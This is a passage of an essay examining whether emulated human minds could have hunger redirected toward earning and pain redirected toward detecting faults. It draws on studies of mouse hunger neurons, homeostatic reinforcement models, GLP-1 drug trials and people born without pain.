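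He was right about the interfaces, because reading a movement command out of the cortex doesn't show that anyone could remove or replace a part of the brain without disturbing the rest. But Hanson's analogy is about abstracting a whole system, and editing one drive is a smaller job. Programmers often patch old software they only partly understand. Neuroscientists can already destroy a mouse's hunger neurons, or silence cells that make its pain unpleasant, without deciphering the rest of its brain. Those edits are crude, and making an em hunger for money or love a dull job would take much more knowledge of how the parts work together.

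The two men also disagree less about drives than about intelligence. In a second message in March, Smigrodzki agreed with Hanson that it would take a long time to figure out the lower brain. He found this reassuring for designers of artificial intelligence, because those regions integrate information from the gut and have little to do with being smart. The delay would still be a problem for someone who wants to edit an em's hunger. His division between the lower brain and the rest doesn't exactly separate drives from everything else, because the hypothalamus lies just above the midbrain and pain also involves the cortex. Even so, his view, the more optimistic of the two, implies that drives are some of the hardest things in the brain to edit.

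In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gave a more general reason for caution. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so enlarging the frontal cortex, for example, would put the surrounding parts in conditions they did not evolve for. The same reasoning applies to removing a drive. The chemicals that carry hunger and reward signals often have other functions too, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that neuromodulation affects mood, consciousness, learning and perception. An edit that reduced an em's appetite could easily also change how it felt about its friends.

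But living things tolerate a good deal of disturbance. People survive kidney transplants and recover surprisingly well from some brain injuries, and many take drugs that act throughout the brain. Evolution also faced limits that ems would not, such as scarce food and the width of the birth canal, so some changes that were impractical for evolution might be easy to make in ems. Yudkowsky's argument is weakest against changes that affect every part equally. Running an em a thousand times faster doesn't change how its parts relate to each other, as long as its simulated body and surroundings speed up too. The argument applies more strongly to removing hunger, which changes one part without adjusting the others that work with it.

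### Experiments on copies

Hanson's object code would be less of an obstacle if researchers could experiment on it quickly. Smigrodzki estimated that one round of altering a mouse's brain and reading out the effects takes six months to a couple of years and requires a university laboratory, while a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. His pessimism about neuroscience applied only until people could upload neural circuits and experiment on them in software, which anyone who owned an em could already do.

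Researchers studying an em could read the state of every simulated cell at any moment, which nobody can do in a living brain. However, Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to know all of a brain's components and interactions without learning how they produce intelligence. Sandberg also wrote on his blog, on the same page as his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, that people who build a simulation still have to run it to see what happens, even though they tend to feel that they know everything about it.

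A trial on emulated minds can be far more informative than a drug trial because it can compare copies of the same mind, rather than different people who vary in genes, diet and luck. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest feeding different variants of one emulation the same recorded sensations, so that any difference in their responses must come from the variants or from chance. This works well for short tests, but in a longer test an edited copy might turn its head and need to see something that isn't in the recording. Small random differences also grow in a system as complex as a brain, so even two unedited copies would diverge. Researchers would need many pairs of copies to tell the effects of an edit from this random divergence.

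Speed helps most with effects that show up early. An em running a thousand times faster than a person lives through a day in 86 seconds, so researchers could find out almost at once whether it still got hungry after an edit. Ten years would take 3.7 days. But the ems waiting for the result usually run at the same speed, so they would wait ten years by their own experience. They could shorten the wait by running the test copies faster than themselves. At a million times human speed, the fastest Hanson considers, ten years would pass in about five minutes, which a typical em would experience as 3.7 days. However, the test copies would need companions, customers and rivals running at the same speed, or researchers would learn nothing about how the edit affects a working life among other people.

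Running copies faster doesn't reduce the amount of computing either. Suppose an edit eventually drives one copy in a thousand mad. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, researchers would need about 3,000 copies (log 0.05 / log 0.999). Each would have to live a different life, because researchers would learn little more from identical copies in identical surroundings than from one copy. If the madness takes ten years to develop, the trial uses 30,000 years of em life. A clan with a million members could pay for that with about 11 days' worth of each member's running costs, but a lone em on a subsistence wage couldn't. The result might not apply to another clan, because its members' brains are wired differently.

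Combining edits is harder still. If a clan found 20 edits that were each safe on their own, it would have 190 pairs to test and more than a million possible combinations. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect trouble from combinations, since each edit changes the conditions in which the others have to work.

The test ems also have to be realistic enough to develop the problem. In a living brain, connections between neurons can change within hours or days, and the branches of neurons grow and retract over months. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably leave out the growth of new neurons. But a trial that ran these simplified ems for ten simulated years could miss slow harm because the model lacked the process that causes it.

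Some harm would be hard to recognise even in a perfect model. For example, an edit might make an em a little colder towards its friends every year. The em might never notice, or might sincerely prefer being that way. Someone could detect the change by comparing the em with unedited copies, but only if they measured warmth as well as output. Even then, the comparison wouldn't settle which version was better.

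Backups make it safer to try an edit, because the clan can abandon the edited copy and restart from the saved version. The restored em loses whatever it gained during the trial, which is little after an afternoon but after ten years includes a decade of skills, friendships and memories. Removing the edit while keeping the memories would be much harder, because the rest of the brain would have adjusted to it. Adult mice starve without their hunger neurons, while newborns largely cope. If ems respond similarly, the age at which an em loses a drive could matter as much as how long it goes without it.

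Restoring a backup also doesn't help the copy that went mad. If ems can feel, a search for safe edits could involve thousands of miserable lives, and the restored clan member would remember none of them. On his blog, Sandberg asked neuroscientists not to assume that a simulation feels nothing just because it is a simulation.

An employer who needs only spurs could avoid most of these costs by testing an edit for one simulated day and ignoring any effect that would take a year to appear. Edits that remove hunger or tiredness might therefore become common among spurs long before any clan was willing to use them on members it meant to keep.

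## Hunger as a tracker of resources

Hunger has the most obvious new use of the drives Hanson wanted to redirect, because an em on a subsistence wage always has hardware to pay for. Neuroscientists have traced much of the path from a shortage of energy to a search for food, mostly in mice. Their work gives some idea of what an editor would have to change, and what an em might lose if someone removed its hunger instead of redirecting it.

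### From an energy shortage to a search for food

Leptin levels fall as fat stores shrink. The stomach makes ghrelin, a hormone that increases appetite. A review, *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, lists both hormones, along with low glucose, among the signals that affect AgRP neurons. These cells are in the hypothalamus and are named after agouti-related protein, which they release. Fasting makes them more active. When researchers activate them artificially, even a sated mouse eats voraciously.

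Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded the natural activity of these neurons through an optical fibre in awake mice. An injection of ghrelin raised their activity by 71% within five minutes. In hungry mice, activity began to fall as soon as the researchers put food in the cage, although they had expected it to fall gradually as the mice ate. In mice that had fasted overnight, 96% of the fall happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper about the size of a food pellet had little effect. Peanut butter had a larger effect than ordinary chow, and it lowered activity by 24% even in well-fed mice, which barely responded to chow. The fall doesn't last unless the mouse then gets to eat.

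Zachary Knight, whose laboratory did the work, told UCSF (2015) that the circuit mainly controls finding food. A drug that acted on it might change whether someone goes to the grocery store without changing whether they take another bite. This is encouraging for Hanson's proposal, because looking for paid work is much more like looking for food than like eating it.

If AgRP neurons have quieted by the time a mouse starts to eat, something else must keep it eating. Knight's group had found that a brief burst of activity in these neurons causes hunger that lasts for tens of minutes afterwards. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* traces this to neuropeptide Y, which the cells also release. Mice whose AgRP neurons couldn't release it didn't eat after the burst, but they did once it was restored in those neurons alone. An emulation that copied the firing of these cells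 but not their slow chemical signals might therefore look for food but lose interest after finding it.

Researchers disagree about how AgRP neurons motivate an animal. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoided having these neurons activated. They concluded that the neurons produce an unpleasant state from which the animal learns. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) presents evidence that the neurons instead make food more attractive. After one trial in which experimenters activated the neurons before giving mice a particular food, the mice overate that food. The findings are compatible, since a state could be unpleasant while it lasts and still make the next meal more rewarding. But anyone editing an emulation would need to know how much of the motivation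 comes from each effect, especially if they hoped to keep the motivation and remove the unpleasantness.

### What ten hours of computing are worth

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for how a need turns into a reward. They treat the body as a set of quantities, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point. If h is the current level of one quantity and h* is its set point, the drive is

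D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

In words, an animal's drive is the m-th root of the summed n-th powers of its distances from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin show that the formula fits several known features of animal behaviour if n is greater than m and both are greater than 1. For example, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

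Suppose an em has one need, computing time, with a set point of 100 prepaid hours. If n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is the square of the difference between its prepaid hours and 100.

| Change in prepaid hours | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 3,600 | 2,500 | 1,100 |
| 70 to 80 | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| 90 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 to 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same ten hours are worth 11 times as much to the em with 40 hours as to the em with 90, so the em would work hard when it was short of hours and ease off as it approached 100. In the last row, the formula penalizes going over the set point. That makes sense for glucose, because too much harms an animal, but a larger balance doesn't harm an em. An editor would probably set the drive to zero above 100 hours.

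The formula also makes the em cautious. At 40 hours, it would prefer a certain ten hours, worth 1,100 units, to an even chance of 20 hours or nothing, worth 1,000 on average. This caution is usually sensible, but if the em's landlord demanded 55 hours by midnight, only the gamble could save it, and the formula would still rank the certain ten hours higher. The formula also gives no special weight to reaching zero, although an em that does so may cease to exist. An em that falls from ten hours to zero loses 1,900 units, less than twice the 1,100 it loses in falling from 50 to 40.

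Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps itself as close as possible to its set points, provided that it values sooner rewards above later ones. If an em weighted all times equally, falling from 100 hours to 10 and climbing back would leave its total reward unchanged, because it would lose 8,100 units and then regain them. In their simulations, an agent that started 30 units from its set point never strayed more than 40 units away in a million steps. But that agent could choose to move up or down at every step, while an em's balance also depends on its customers and its landlord.

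Their theory also allows for planning ahead. In an experiment they cite, animals received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, the animals learned to counteract the cooling when the cue came. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. An em with the same kind of drive could learn to take extra work shortly before its rent usually went up.

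Other researchers have since used the theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses rewards of this kind to train artificial agents. A program can evidently have such a drive without a brain like ours. It is harder to say whether the drive in a scanned brain would respond to a new need.

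### Connecting hunger to a bank balance

An editor would start with the inputs to hunger, calculating the simulated body's leptin, ghrelin and glucose levels from the em's account balance. Changing only one of them might not be enough. Injected ghrelin makes AgRP neurons more active within seconds, but according to the review *Ghrelin*, destroying the ghrelin-producing cells of adult mice didn't change how much the mice ate or weighed. So adding ghrelin when the account ran low could probably make an em hungry, but removing it when the account was full wouldn't reliably end its hunger.

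An em that was short of money would still want lunch, so the editor would also have to change what counts as food. The mice in the experiments by Chen and colleagues responded to chow on the first trial, and to chocolate they had never encountered before. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes a circuit through which the smell of food produces satiety before a meal. A job offer has no smell, so the editor would have to find where the brain's recognition of food reaches the hunger circuits, connect the em's recognition of paid work there, and disconnect real and virtual food. If the old connection stayed, seeing food could relieve the em's hunger while it was still short of money.

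Disconnecting hunger from food would spoil the virtual dinners that Hanson expects ems to enjoy. Because an em is software, its editor might try duplicating the AgRP neurons, with one set for meals and one for money. But both sets would send signals to the same parts of the brain, so the em might have trouble telling the two needs apart.

The timing of the reward is another difficulty. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead. Animals that got the water by mouth switched to the yellow key, but those that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach did not. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the value of food or water from its taste and feel, without waiting for the body to absorb it. Wages that arrive in an account without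 the em sensing anything are like water through the tube. An em would need something like a taste that signals money as soon as it finished a job, even if the customer paid a month later.

A person scanned at 40 has spent decades learning to go to the kitchen when hungry, and the em would start with that habit. If finishing paid work now relieved the hunger and going to the kitchen didn't, the old habit should weaken and a new one should form, much as the animals abandoned the green key. This learning might be quick, since brief AgRP stimulation can attach a mouse's appetite to a particular flavour in one trial. But those mice were learning to want a food, so the result doesn't show whether the same neurons could make an animal want something other than food.

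### Panic, hoarding and counterfeit food

Even a successful redirection could make an em behave badly. Activating AgRP neurons in a mouse that has no food available makes it behave more repetitively and compulsively, according to the review *The Role of Glial Cells in Regulating Feeding Behavior*. An em with a low balance and no work on offer might respond by checking the job listings hundreds of times an hour, using up computing time it couldn't afford. The urgency might also outlast the shortage. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* cites evidence that an animal can be led to eat when it doesn't need to by situations it previously experienced while hungry. An em that nearly went broke in one virtual office could feel the same urgency whenever it went back there.

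A shortage of computing would also make the em care less about its other needs. Suppose it also needs company, and an evening with friends would bring it from 20 units below its set point for company to 10 units below. With 100 prepaid hours, the evening would be worth 300 units to it. With 40 hours, the evening would be worth about 21, because the shortage of computing dominates the total. Keramati and Gutkin regard this effect as a strength of their formula, since calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. In an animal the effect usually ends with a meal, but an em on a subsistence wage might be short of hours, and so have little interest in friends, for most of its life.

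Setting the drive to zero above 100 hours prevents hoarding only if 100 is the right set point. If an editor chose 1,000 hours, an em with 900 in reserve would still be 100 short, and the same evening with friends would be worth only 7.5 units. The em would keep accumulating hours and neglect almost everything else. An employer might deliberately choose such a set point to make a worker with large savings act as though it were nearly broke.

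Ems could also respond to things that only resemble money. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate how much energy it provides. Their proof that seeking reward keeps an animal near its set points fails when these estimates are biased. If signing a contract felt like being paid, an em might collect contracts from customers who never paid and discover its mistake only when its account was empty. A fraudster who learned which signals relieved the em's hunger could use them to exploit it, as makers of junk food exploit people.

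### A number on a screen

An em could avoid all this rewiring by reading its balance and making a plan. It would know that it had 40 hours, that 55 were due at midnight, and that the certain ten wouldn't be enough. It could also see that a month of unpaid training would raise its wages later. Hunger is a poor guide to these choices because it responds to the size of a shortage and to learned cues, whereas an em that plans can allow for a deadline it has never faced before.

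The em would find hunger harder to ignore than its balance of hours. An alarm could interrupt an em absorbed in a hobby, but the hobby would be just as attractive afterward. Redirected hunger would make the hobby less appealing and work more appealing as the hours ran down. The same effect would make unpaid training less appealing, which could keep the em poor.

Hunger may also help with learning. Scientists often restrict an animal's food to make it learn a laboratory task faster, and *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* cites studies in which calorie restriction or ghrelin improved performance on simple object-recognition tasks. But the paper's own result is that silencing the hunger neurons promoted one kind of learning, so more hunger wouldn't necessarily help ems learn faster.

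### Mice without hunger neurons

Researchers can test what hunger adds by destroying AgRP neurons. In *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005) bred mice whose AgRP neurons carried the human receptor for diphtheria toxin, so that an injection of the toxin would kill only those cells.

Adult mice nearly stopped eating within about a week of the injection and lost roughly 20% of their body weight. They could still reach the feeding tubes and lick, since they drank more water than before. They survived when the researchers put liquid food into them by hand. Pups that received the toxin soon after birth lost about 85% of the cells, but grew up only about 11% lighter than normal and ate as much as other mice. Luquet and colleagues suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself around the loss and that an adult brain can't readily do so.

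An em starts from a scan, usually of an adult, so the adult result looks more relevant. To get the benefits of early removal, someone would have to scan an infant and raise it as an em. But the starvation may have had less to do with hunger than it seems. *Loss of GABAergic signaling by AgRP neurons to the parabrachial nucleus leads to starvation* (Wu, Howell and Palmiter, 2009) attributes it to the loss of GABA, an inhibitory chemical that AgRP neurons supply to a region of the brainstem. Eleven days of a drug that partly imitates GABA kept the mice eating and alive. On this account, the mice starved because the rest of the brain had come to depend on a steady signal that suddenly stopped. Someone editing an em could delete the neurons and keep supplying that signal.

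Whether adult mice starve without AgRP neurons is also in dispute. Other researchers have since destroyed nearly all of these neurons and found no obvious change in everyday eating or weight, although the mice ate less than normal after a fast. If they are right, adult mice can manage without these neurons as long as food is always available, and the neurons matter most after a shortage.

Experiments on mice that lost these cells as newborns support the same conclusion. *The p75 neurotrophin receptor in AgRP neurons is necessary for homeostatic feeding and food anticipation* describes earlier findings that such mice behave normally with unlimited food. When food is available only during the day, when mice normally sleep, they don't eat more during those hours or become active beforehand. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, mice that lost most of these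 neurons as newborns were worse at finding food when they had to remember where it was. They did as well as other mice in two tests that didn't involve food, a water maze and learning to fear a threat. By analogy, an em without hunger might do well while work was plentiful but fail to adjust when its customers changed their hours.

Mice can't read an account balance, however, so their difficulties probably overstate those of an em that can. Mice without AgRP neurons can also survive if someone else feeds them. In *Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons*, researchers pumped measured amounts of liquid food into the stomachs of adult mice before and after destroying these neurons. The mice lived and kept gaining weight, though they put on less fat than normal. An em whose employer pays its landlord directly is in much the same position, and its survival depends on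 the employer continuing to pay.

### Turning hunger down in people

Millions of people now take drugs such as semaglutide, which reduce hunger by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. People on these drugs eat less, but they can still notice that it is lunchtime and decide to have something. These people are better evidence than mice about ems that can plan, although the drugs only weaken hunger.

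Anyone editing an em to feel less hunger would need to know whether its other wants would weaken too. If hunger shares many of its mechanisms with wanting in general, the em might also care less about its work. In people, the best-studied case is alcohol, because patients taking hunger-reducing drugs for diabetes or obesity unexpectedly reported less interest in drinking.

The first randomised trial tested an older drug, exenatide, on 127 people with alcohol use disorder, of whom only 58 completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* (2026). Exenatide didn't improve the main drinking outcome overall, but it weakened the brain's response to pictures of alcohol or other cues, and there were signs of a benefit among participants with obesity.

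*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot et al., 2025) had clearer results. According to a review, *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* (2026), low doses reduced how much participants drank in a laboratory session, how much they drank on drinking days, and their weekly craving. The semaglutide group lost about 5% of its body weight, while the placebo group's weight barely changed. The drug had no significant effect on depression scores, which is some evidence that it hadn't simply made everything less appealing. The review also says dulaglutide, another drug of this type, reduced drinking compared with a placebo.

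A September 2026 editorial, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, reports that further semaglutide trials had between them found fewer heavy-drinking days and fewer alcohol-related problems, though the effects varied across measures. It leaves the cause open. The drugs might act on reward in the brain, or people might drink less because they have lost weight or because the treatment makes alcohol unpleasant.

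Turning down hunger inside an em's brain wouldn't make it lose weight or upset its stomach. If weight loss and upset stomachs are why people on GLP-1 drugs drink less, the em's other wants might be unaffected. If the drugs weaken reward more generally, the em could lose some of its enthusiasm for work along with its appetite. Even then, a weaker craving for alcohol in people with a drinking problem wouldn't show that they had become less curious or less fond of their friends. One finished trial might help to separate these explanations. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) lists it as comparing semaglutide tablets with a placebo in 135 people and measuring craving, drinking and the brain's response to alcohol cues.

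## Pain as a monitor of damage and errors

Hanson proposed that ems redirect pain to detect defects. This would need a separate detector for each kind of fault, whereas redirecting hunger would need only one new measurement, the em's balance. Each detector would also have to feed into a system that evolved to protect a body.

### From an injury to a lesson

Pain usually begins in nociceptors, nerve cells whose endings respond to damage or to anything about to cause it, such as strong heat or pressure. They send signals to the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, where some circuits trigger reflexes and others pass the signals up to the brain. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) describes one route through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and another through the amygdala, which is also involved in fear. Both reach the anterior cingulate cortex, which is especially important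 to the emotional side of pain. The brain also sends signals back down to the dorsal horn that weaken or strengthen the incoming ones, so the same injury can hurt much more at one time than at another.

In *Pain*, the neuroscientist Ben Seymour (2019) argues that this variation makes sense if pain is mainly a signal for controlling behaviour. The fastest responses, such as pulling a hand away, begin within a few hundred milliseconds. Pain that persists after an injury discourages unnecessary activity while the body heals, and the injured area becomes so tender that even a light touch can hurt. But Seymour thinks most of pain's benefit comes from learning. A child who touches a hot stove benefits a little from pulling away quickly and far more from avoiding the stove afterwards.

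Learning is harder when the mistake happens long before the pain. If five actions in a row end in pain, the learner has to work out which one was wrong, which engineers call the credit assignment problem. Seymour proposes that the brain solves it by comparing each prediction of pain with the next one:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here V is the pain the learner predicts at each step, r is any pain that arrives between one step and the next, and δ is the error in the earlier prediction. The learner corrects V(now) by a fraction of δ. Suppose an em keeps doing a five-step job that ends in 10 units of pain and corrects half of each error.

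| Attempt | Predicted pain at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 9.7 |

The warning moves back one step each time and reaches the first step on the fifth attempt. People can often learn faster by reasoning about causes or by listening to someone who has already been hurt, and Seymour includes these abilities in his model. A clan would have a more direct method that wouldn't require any copy to feel pain. It could restart a copy from each of the five steps, have it act differently there, and see which changes prevented the fault.

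Seymour also predicts that a sudden pain should hurt more when there is a lot to learn from it, plenty of time to use the lesson, and some way to act on it. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* (2025) likewise treats pain as a control signal that becomes ineffective when someone can't respond to it. It also describes the opposite theory, that losing control makes pain more unpleasant. Whichever theory is right, an alarm would be useful to an em only if the em could do something about the fault.

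Even a useful alarm might stop working if the em earned enough by ignoring it. Seymour describes experiments in which a painful stimulus comes before food. After training, the stimulus produces anticipation of the meal instead of distress. An em whose best-paid work always set off its alarm might likewise come to welcome the alarm.

### Children who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died at about 14, after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers could examine him. They then studied six children aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan, who had never felt pain in any part of their bodies.

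All six children had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in the first four years of life, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. Two had scalded themselves painlessly. Yet the children could feel touch, pressure and tickling and tell hot food from cold, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal. The cause was a mutation in both copies of SCN9A, a gene for a sodium channel that is abundant in nociceptors and probably helps them to fire. When Cox and colleagues put the normal gene into cultured human cells, the cells produced a large electric current, but with the children's versions the current was no greater than background.

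*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three other patients, Bedouin sisters aged 15, 5 and 3, with burns, broken bones, amputated toes and missing tongue tips. According to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, such injuries are one reason affected children live shorter lives, although Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the three families they studied.

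Touch and normal intelligence evidently didn't keep these children safe. But the worst biting happened before they were old enough to understand it, and the older ones had learned which events should hurt, even acting as if in pain after football tackles. An em scanned as an adult would already know not to bite its tongue, and a virtual tongue would be easy to replace. It would be more like these children when it faced dangers no human had learned to avoid, such as a stranger's offer to edit it for free. Pain seems to matter most to those still learning what can damage them, and the first ems would still have to learn to avoid most of the things that could damage them.

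### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a woman treated in Scotland, has reached old age with very little pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she had an operation on her thumb joint that is normally very painful, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol once the anaesthetic block wore off. The year before, surgeons had replaced her hip, which was severely worn but had never hurt. She had often cut and burned herself, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also forgot words in the middle of sentences and mislaid her keys.

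Cameron has a common genetic variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance called anandamide. She also has a rare deletion close to the FAAH gene. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the blood of four comparison subjects. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, later made the same deletion in one of the two copies in cultured human cells, which cut the amount of FAAH transcript by about half. They also found unusual activity in a network of other genes in Cameron's skin cells.

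Her life is good evidence that an adult can manage without normal pain, at least with doctors nearby. She had two children and no medical conditions apart from arthritis, and nobody diagnosed her insensitivity until she was 66. She had no warning that her hip was wearing out, though Habib and colleagues don't claim that pain would have saved the joint. But she is only one person, and geneticists would probably never have heard of someone with the same mutations who died young in an accident.

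The woman differs from other people in more than pain, which matters for anyone planning to remove an em's pain. She also has less fear, a worse memory and wounds that heal quickly, and one case can't show which of these differences protected her and which put her at risk. Drug developers have tried to produce the same pain relief by blocking FAAH. Mikaeili and colleagues report that none of these drugs has reached the clinic after human trials, and that one caused a fatal brain reaction through its effects on other targets.

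### Five faults and what would catch them

Brain tissue has no nociceptors, so a scanned brain contains nothing that would cause pain when its data became corrupted. Someone would have to build a detector to make corruption painful. But a program that can detect a fault can often start the repair too, without alerting the em.

| Fault | Best detector | Repair | What a pain-like alarm could add |
|---|---|---|---|
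| Corrupted data | Checksum | Intact backup | Almost nothing |
| Failing hardware | Repeated calculations, temperature sensors | Move to another computer | A reason to slow down, if the em's workload is the cause |
| Tampering | Checksum stored elsewhere | Backup from before the intrusion | Caution about whatever let the intruder in |
| Bad edit | Comparison with unedited copies | Backup from before the edit | An early report that something feels wrong |
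| Mental ageing | The same tests repeated over years | Younger backup | Perhaps a push to vary its work |

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a whole file. Changing even one bit of the file almost always changes the number, so a mismatch with the earlier number reveals corruption. An intruder who can alter both the file and the recorded number can hide the change, so the owner should store the number separately.

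Checksums work for an em in storage, but a running em is supposed to change from moment to moment. To check it for errors, its operator would have to run the same stretch of its life on two computers, with the same starting state and inputs, and compare the results. Doing this all the time would double the hardware bill, which an em on a subsistence wage couldn't afford. Rechecking one second in every hundred would add only 1% to the bill. Within a couple of minutes, that would catch a chip that constantly corrupted the em's thinking, but it would miss 99% of one-off errors.

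None of this would detect mental ageing, which Hanson expects to end every em's working life eventually. It would also miss a bad edit, since the file is exactly what the editor meant to install. To find these problems, someone has to watch how the ems behave. An em that could feel its own thinking becoming slower or more rigid might give an early warning.

In most of these cases, the remedy is the one Hanson suggests for depressed or lovesick ems, which is to return to an earlier version. An early alarm would reduce how much experience the em loses. If an em runs a thousand times faster than a person and its clan discovers a bad edit one calendar day later, reverting the edit erases 2.7 years of the em's experience. A pain-like alarm within the first subjective week would prevent nearly all of that loss.

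Reverting an em also erases whatever it learned from the fault. The restored version is as trusting as it was before it accepted the stranger's edit, and may accept the next one. The clan can leave it a note, but a note probably changes behaviour less reliably than a bad memory, since people often repeat mistakes that others have warned them about. The clan could instead ban its members from accepting edits from strangers.

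### Mistakes and the cingulate cortex

People often describe mistakes at work as painful, even though they damage no tissue. In *Painful intelligence*, Hyvärinen (2022) assumes that frustration is the main cause of suffering, and defines it as failing to reach a goal or reward that an agent wanted or expected. If the brain handled errors and injuries with the same mechanisms, someone editing an emulated mind might find it fairly easy to redirect pain from one to the other.

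The best-known evidence for shared machinery comes from Alexander Shackman and colleagues, who combined the results of many brain-imaging studies in 2011. According to *In Your Face*, they found that pain, negative emotion and cognitive control all activated overlapping parts of the anterior midcingulate cortex. Cognitive control means adjusting behaviour to fit a goal, for example by slowing down after an error. Shackman and colleagues proposed that this area uses information about pain and other punishments to guide behaviour when the right action is uncertain or a mistake could have serious consequences.

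Some behavioural findings fit this. *In Your Face* reports that a risk of punishment improved people's cognitive control and increased error-related activity in the muscle that produces a frown. *The face of control* (2020) used the same muscle to study conflict between competing responses, which it treats as mildly unpleasant in itself.

The overlap is real at the scale of a brain scan, but the smallest spot in a typical scan contains many thousands of neurons, so pain and errors could activate the same spot through different cells. Seymour cites work suggesting that part of this area, or of the insula, responds mainly to how unpleasant a pain is. If so, some of the activity there is specific to pain rather than part of control in general. In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues, including Shackman, still described the evidence for a common control function as limited in a conference abstract in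 the *Book of Posters*. They scanned 23 adults during a painful heat test, a threat of electric shock and a test of mental conflict, which is a small advance on comparing separate studies of different people.

Researchers also divide the cingulate cortex in different ways, and some use "dorsal anterior cingulate" for what others call the midcingulate. According to *The dynamics of pain reappraisal* (2020), pain, negative feeling and control share the upper, rear part of the anterior cingulate, while studies have linked the lower, front part to the unpleasantness of pain. The distinction matters to someone editing an em, because connecting a fault detector to the shared part might make the em more careful without causing it pain.

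Greater activity in the shared part doesn't always mean more pain, either. In *Distraction and cognitive control independently impact parietal and prefrontal response to pain* (2023), participants did a Stroop task, in which they had to ignore a word's meaning. Conflict in the task increased the cingulate's response to painful stimulation but didn't affect participants' sensitivity to pain. Earlier studies had found effects in both directions.

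The overlap gives Hanson some support, since brains clearly have circuits that respond to both harm and error. It doesn't show that an editor could make the pain system respond to a hardware fault, or that the emulation would then learn the right lesson. The overlap also weakens the case for redirecting pain to mistakes at work, because a faithful copy of a person would already slow down, frown and take more care after noticing an error. For errors it missed, the copy would need better detection, which a colleague or a program could provide by pointing them out.

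### When the fault is in the em's judgement

The hardest fault to catch is one that damages the judgement an em would use to recognise it. Suppose a clan tries an edit that makes its members more confident but also worse at noticing their own mistakes. If the edit has weakened the circuits that respond to errors, an inner alarm that depends on those circuits may never go off, and even if it does, the em may confidently explain it away.

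People who have never felt pain don't notice that it's missing. None of the six children whom Cox and colleagues examined knew what pain was like, and other people discovered their broken bones by seeing them limp. Cameron's doctors recognised her condition only after decades of painless injuries. An em that had lost its sense of error could be just as unaware of the loss, so its report that it felt fine would be very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

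An inner alarm can also stay on after the fault is gone, and phantom limb pain is an extreme example. In *Homeostasis after injury*, Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour model a brain that has to estimate how badly injured its body is from uncertain evidence. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) describes a hypothesis from this approach that people who protect an injured limb get less evidence that it has healed, so they keep believing it is injured and the pain may become chronic. Similarly, if an em's alarm once went off while it was learning a language, it might avoid languages for a century and never discover that its clan had fixed the fault soon afterwards.

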